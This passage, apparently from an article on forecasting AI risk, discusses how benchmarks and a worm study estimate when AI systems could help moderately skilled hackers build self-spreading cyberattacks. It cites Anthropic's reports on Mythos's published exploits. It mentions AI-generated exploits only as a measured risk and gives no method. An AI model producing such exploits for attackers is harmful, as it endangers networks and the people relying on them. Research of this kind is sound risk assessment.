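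Transcripts and incident records exist only for AI systems that people have already used. Benchmarks let modellers prepare estimates for systems that don't exist yet, which is why Murray and colleagues chose them. The worm study's condition also concerns future systems, but checking it would require a trial with moderately skilled hackers. Halstead and Righetti had to rely mostly on Anthropic's reports about Mythos, whose published exploits didn't meet all four criteria at once. They could conclude only that an openly available version without safeguards might meet the condition. The median respondents had not expected the condition to be met until around 2030.
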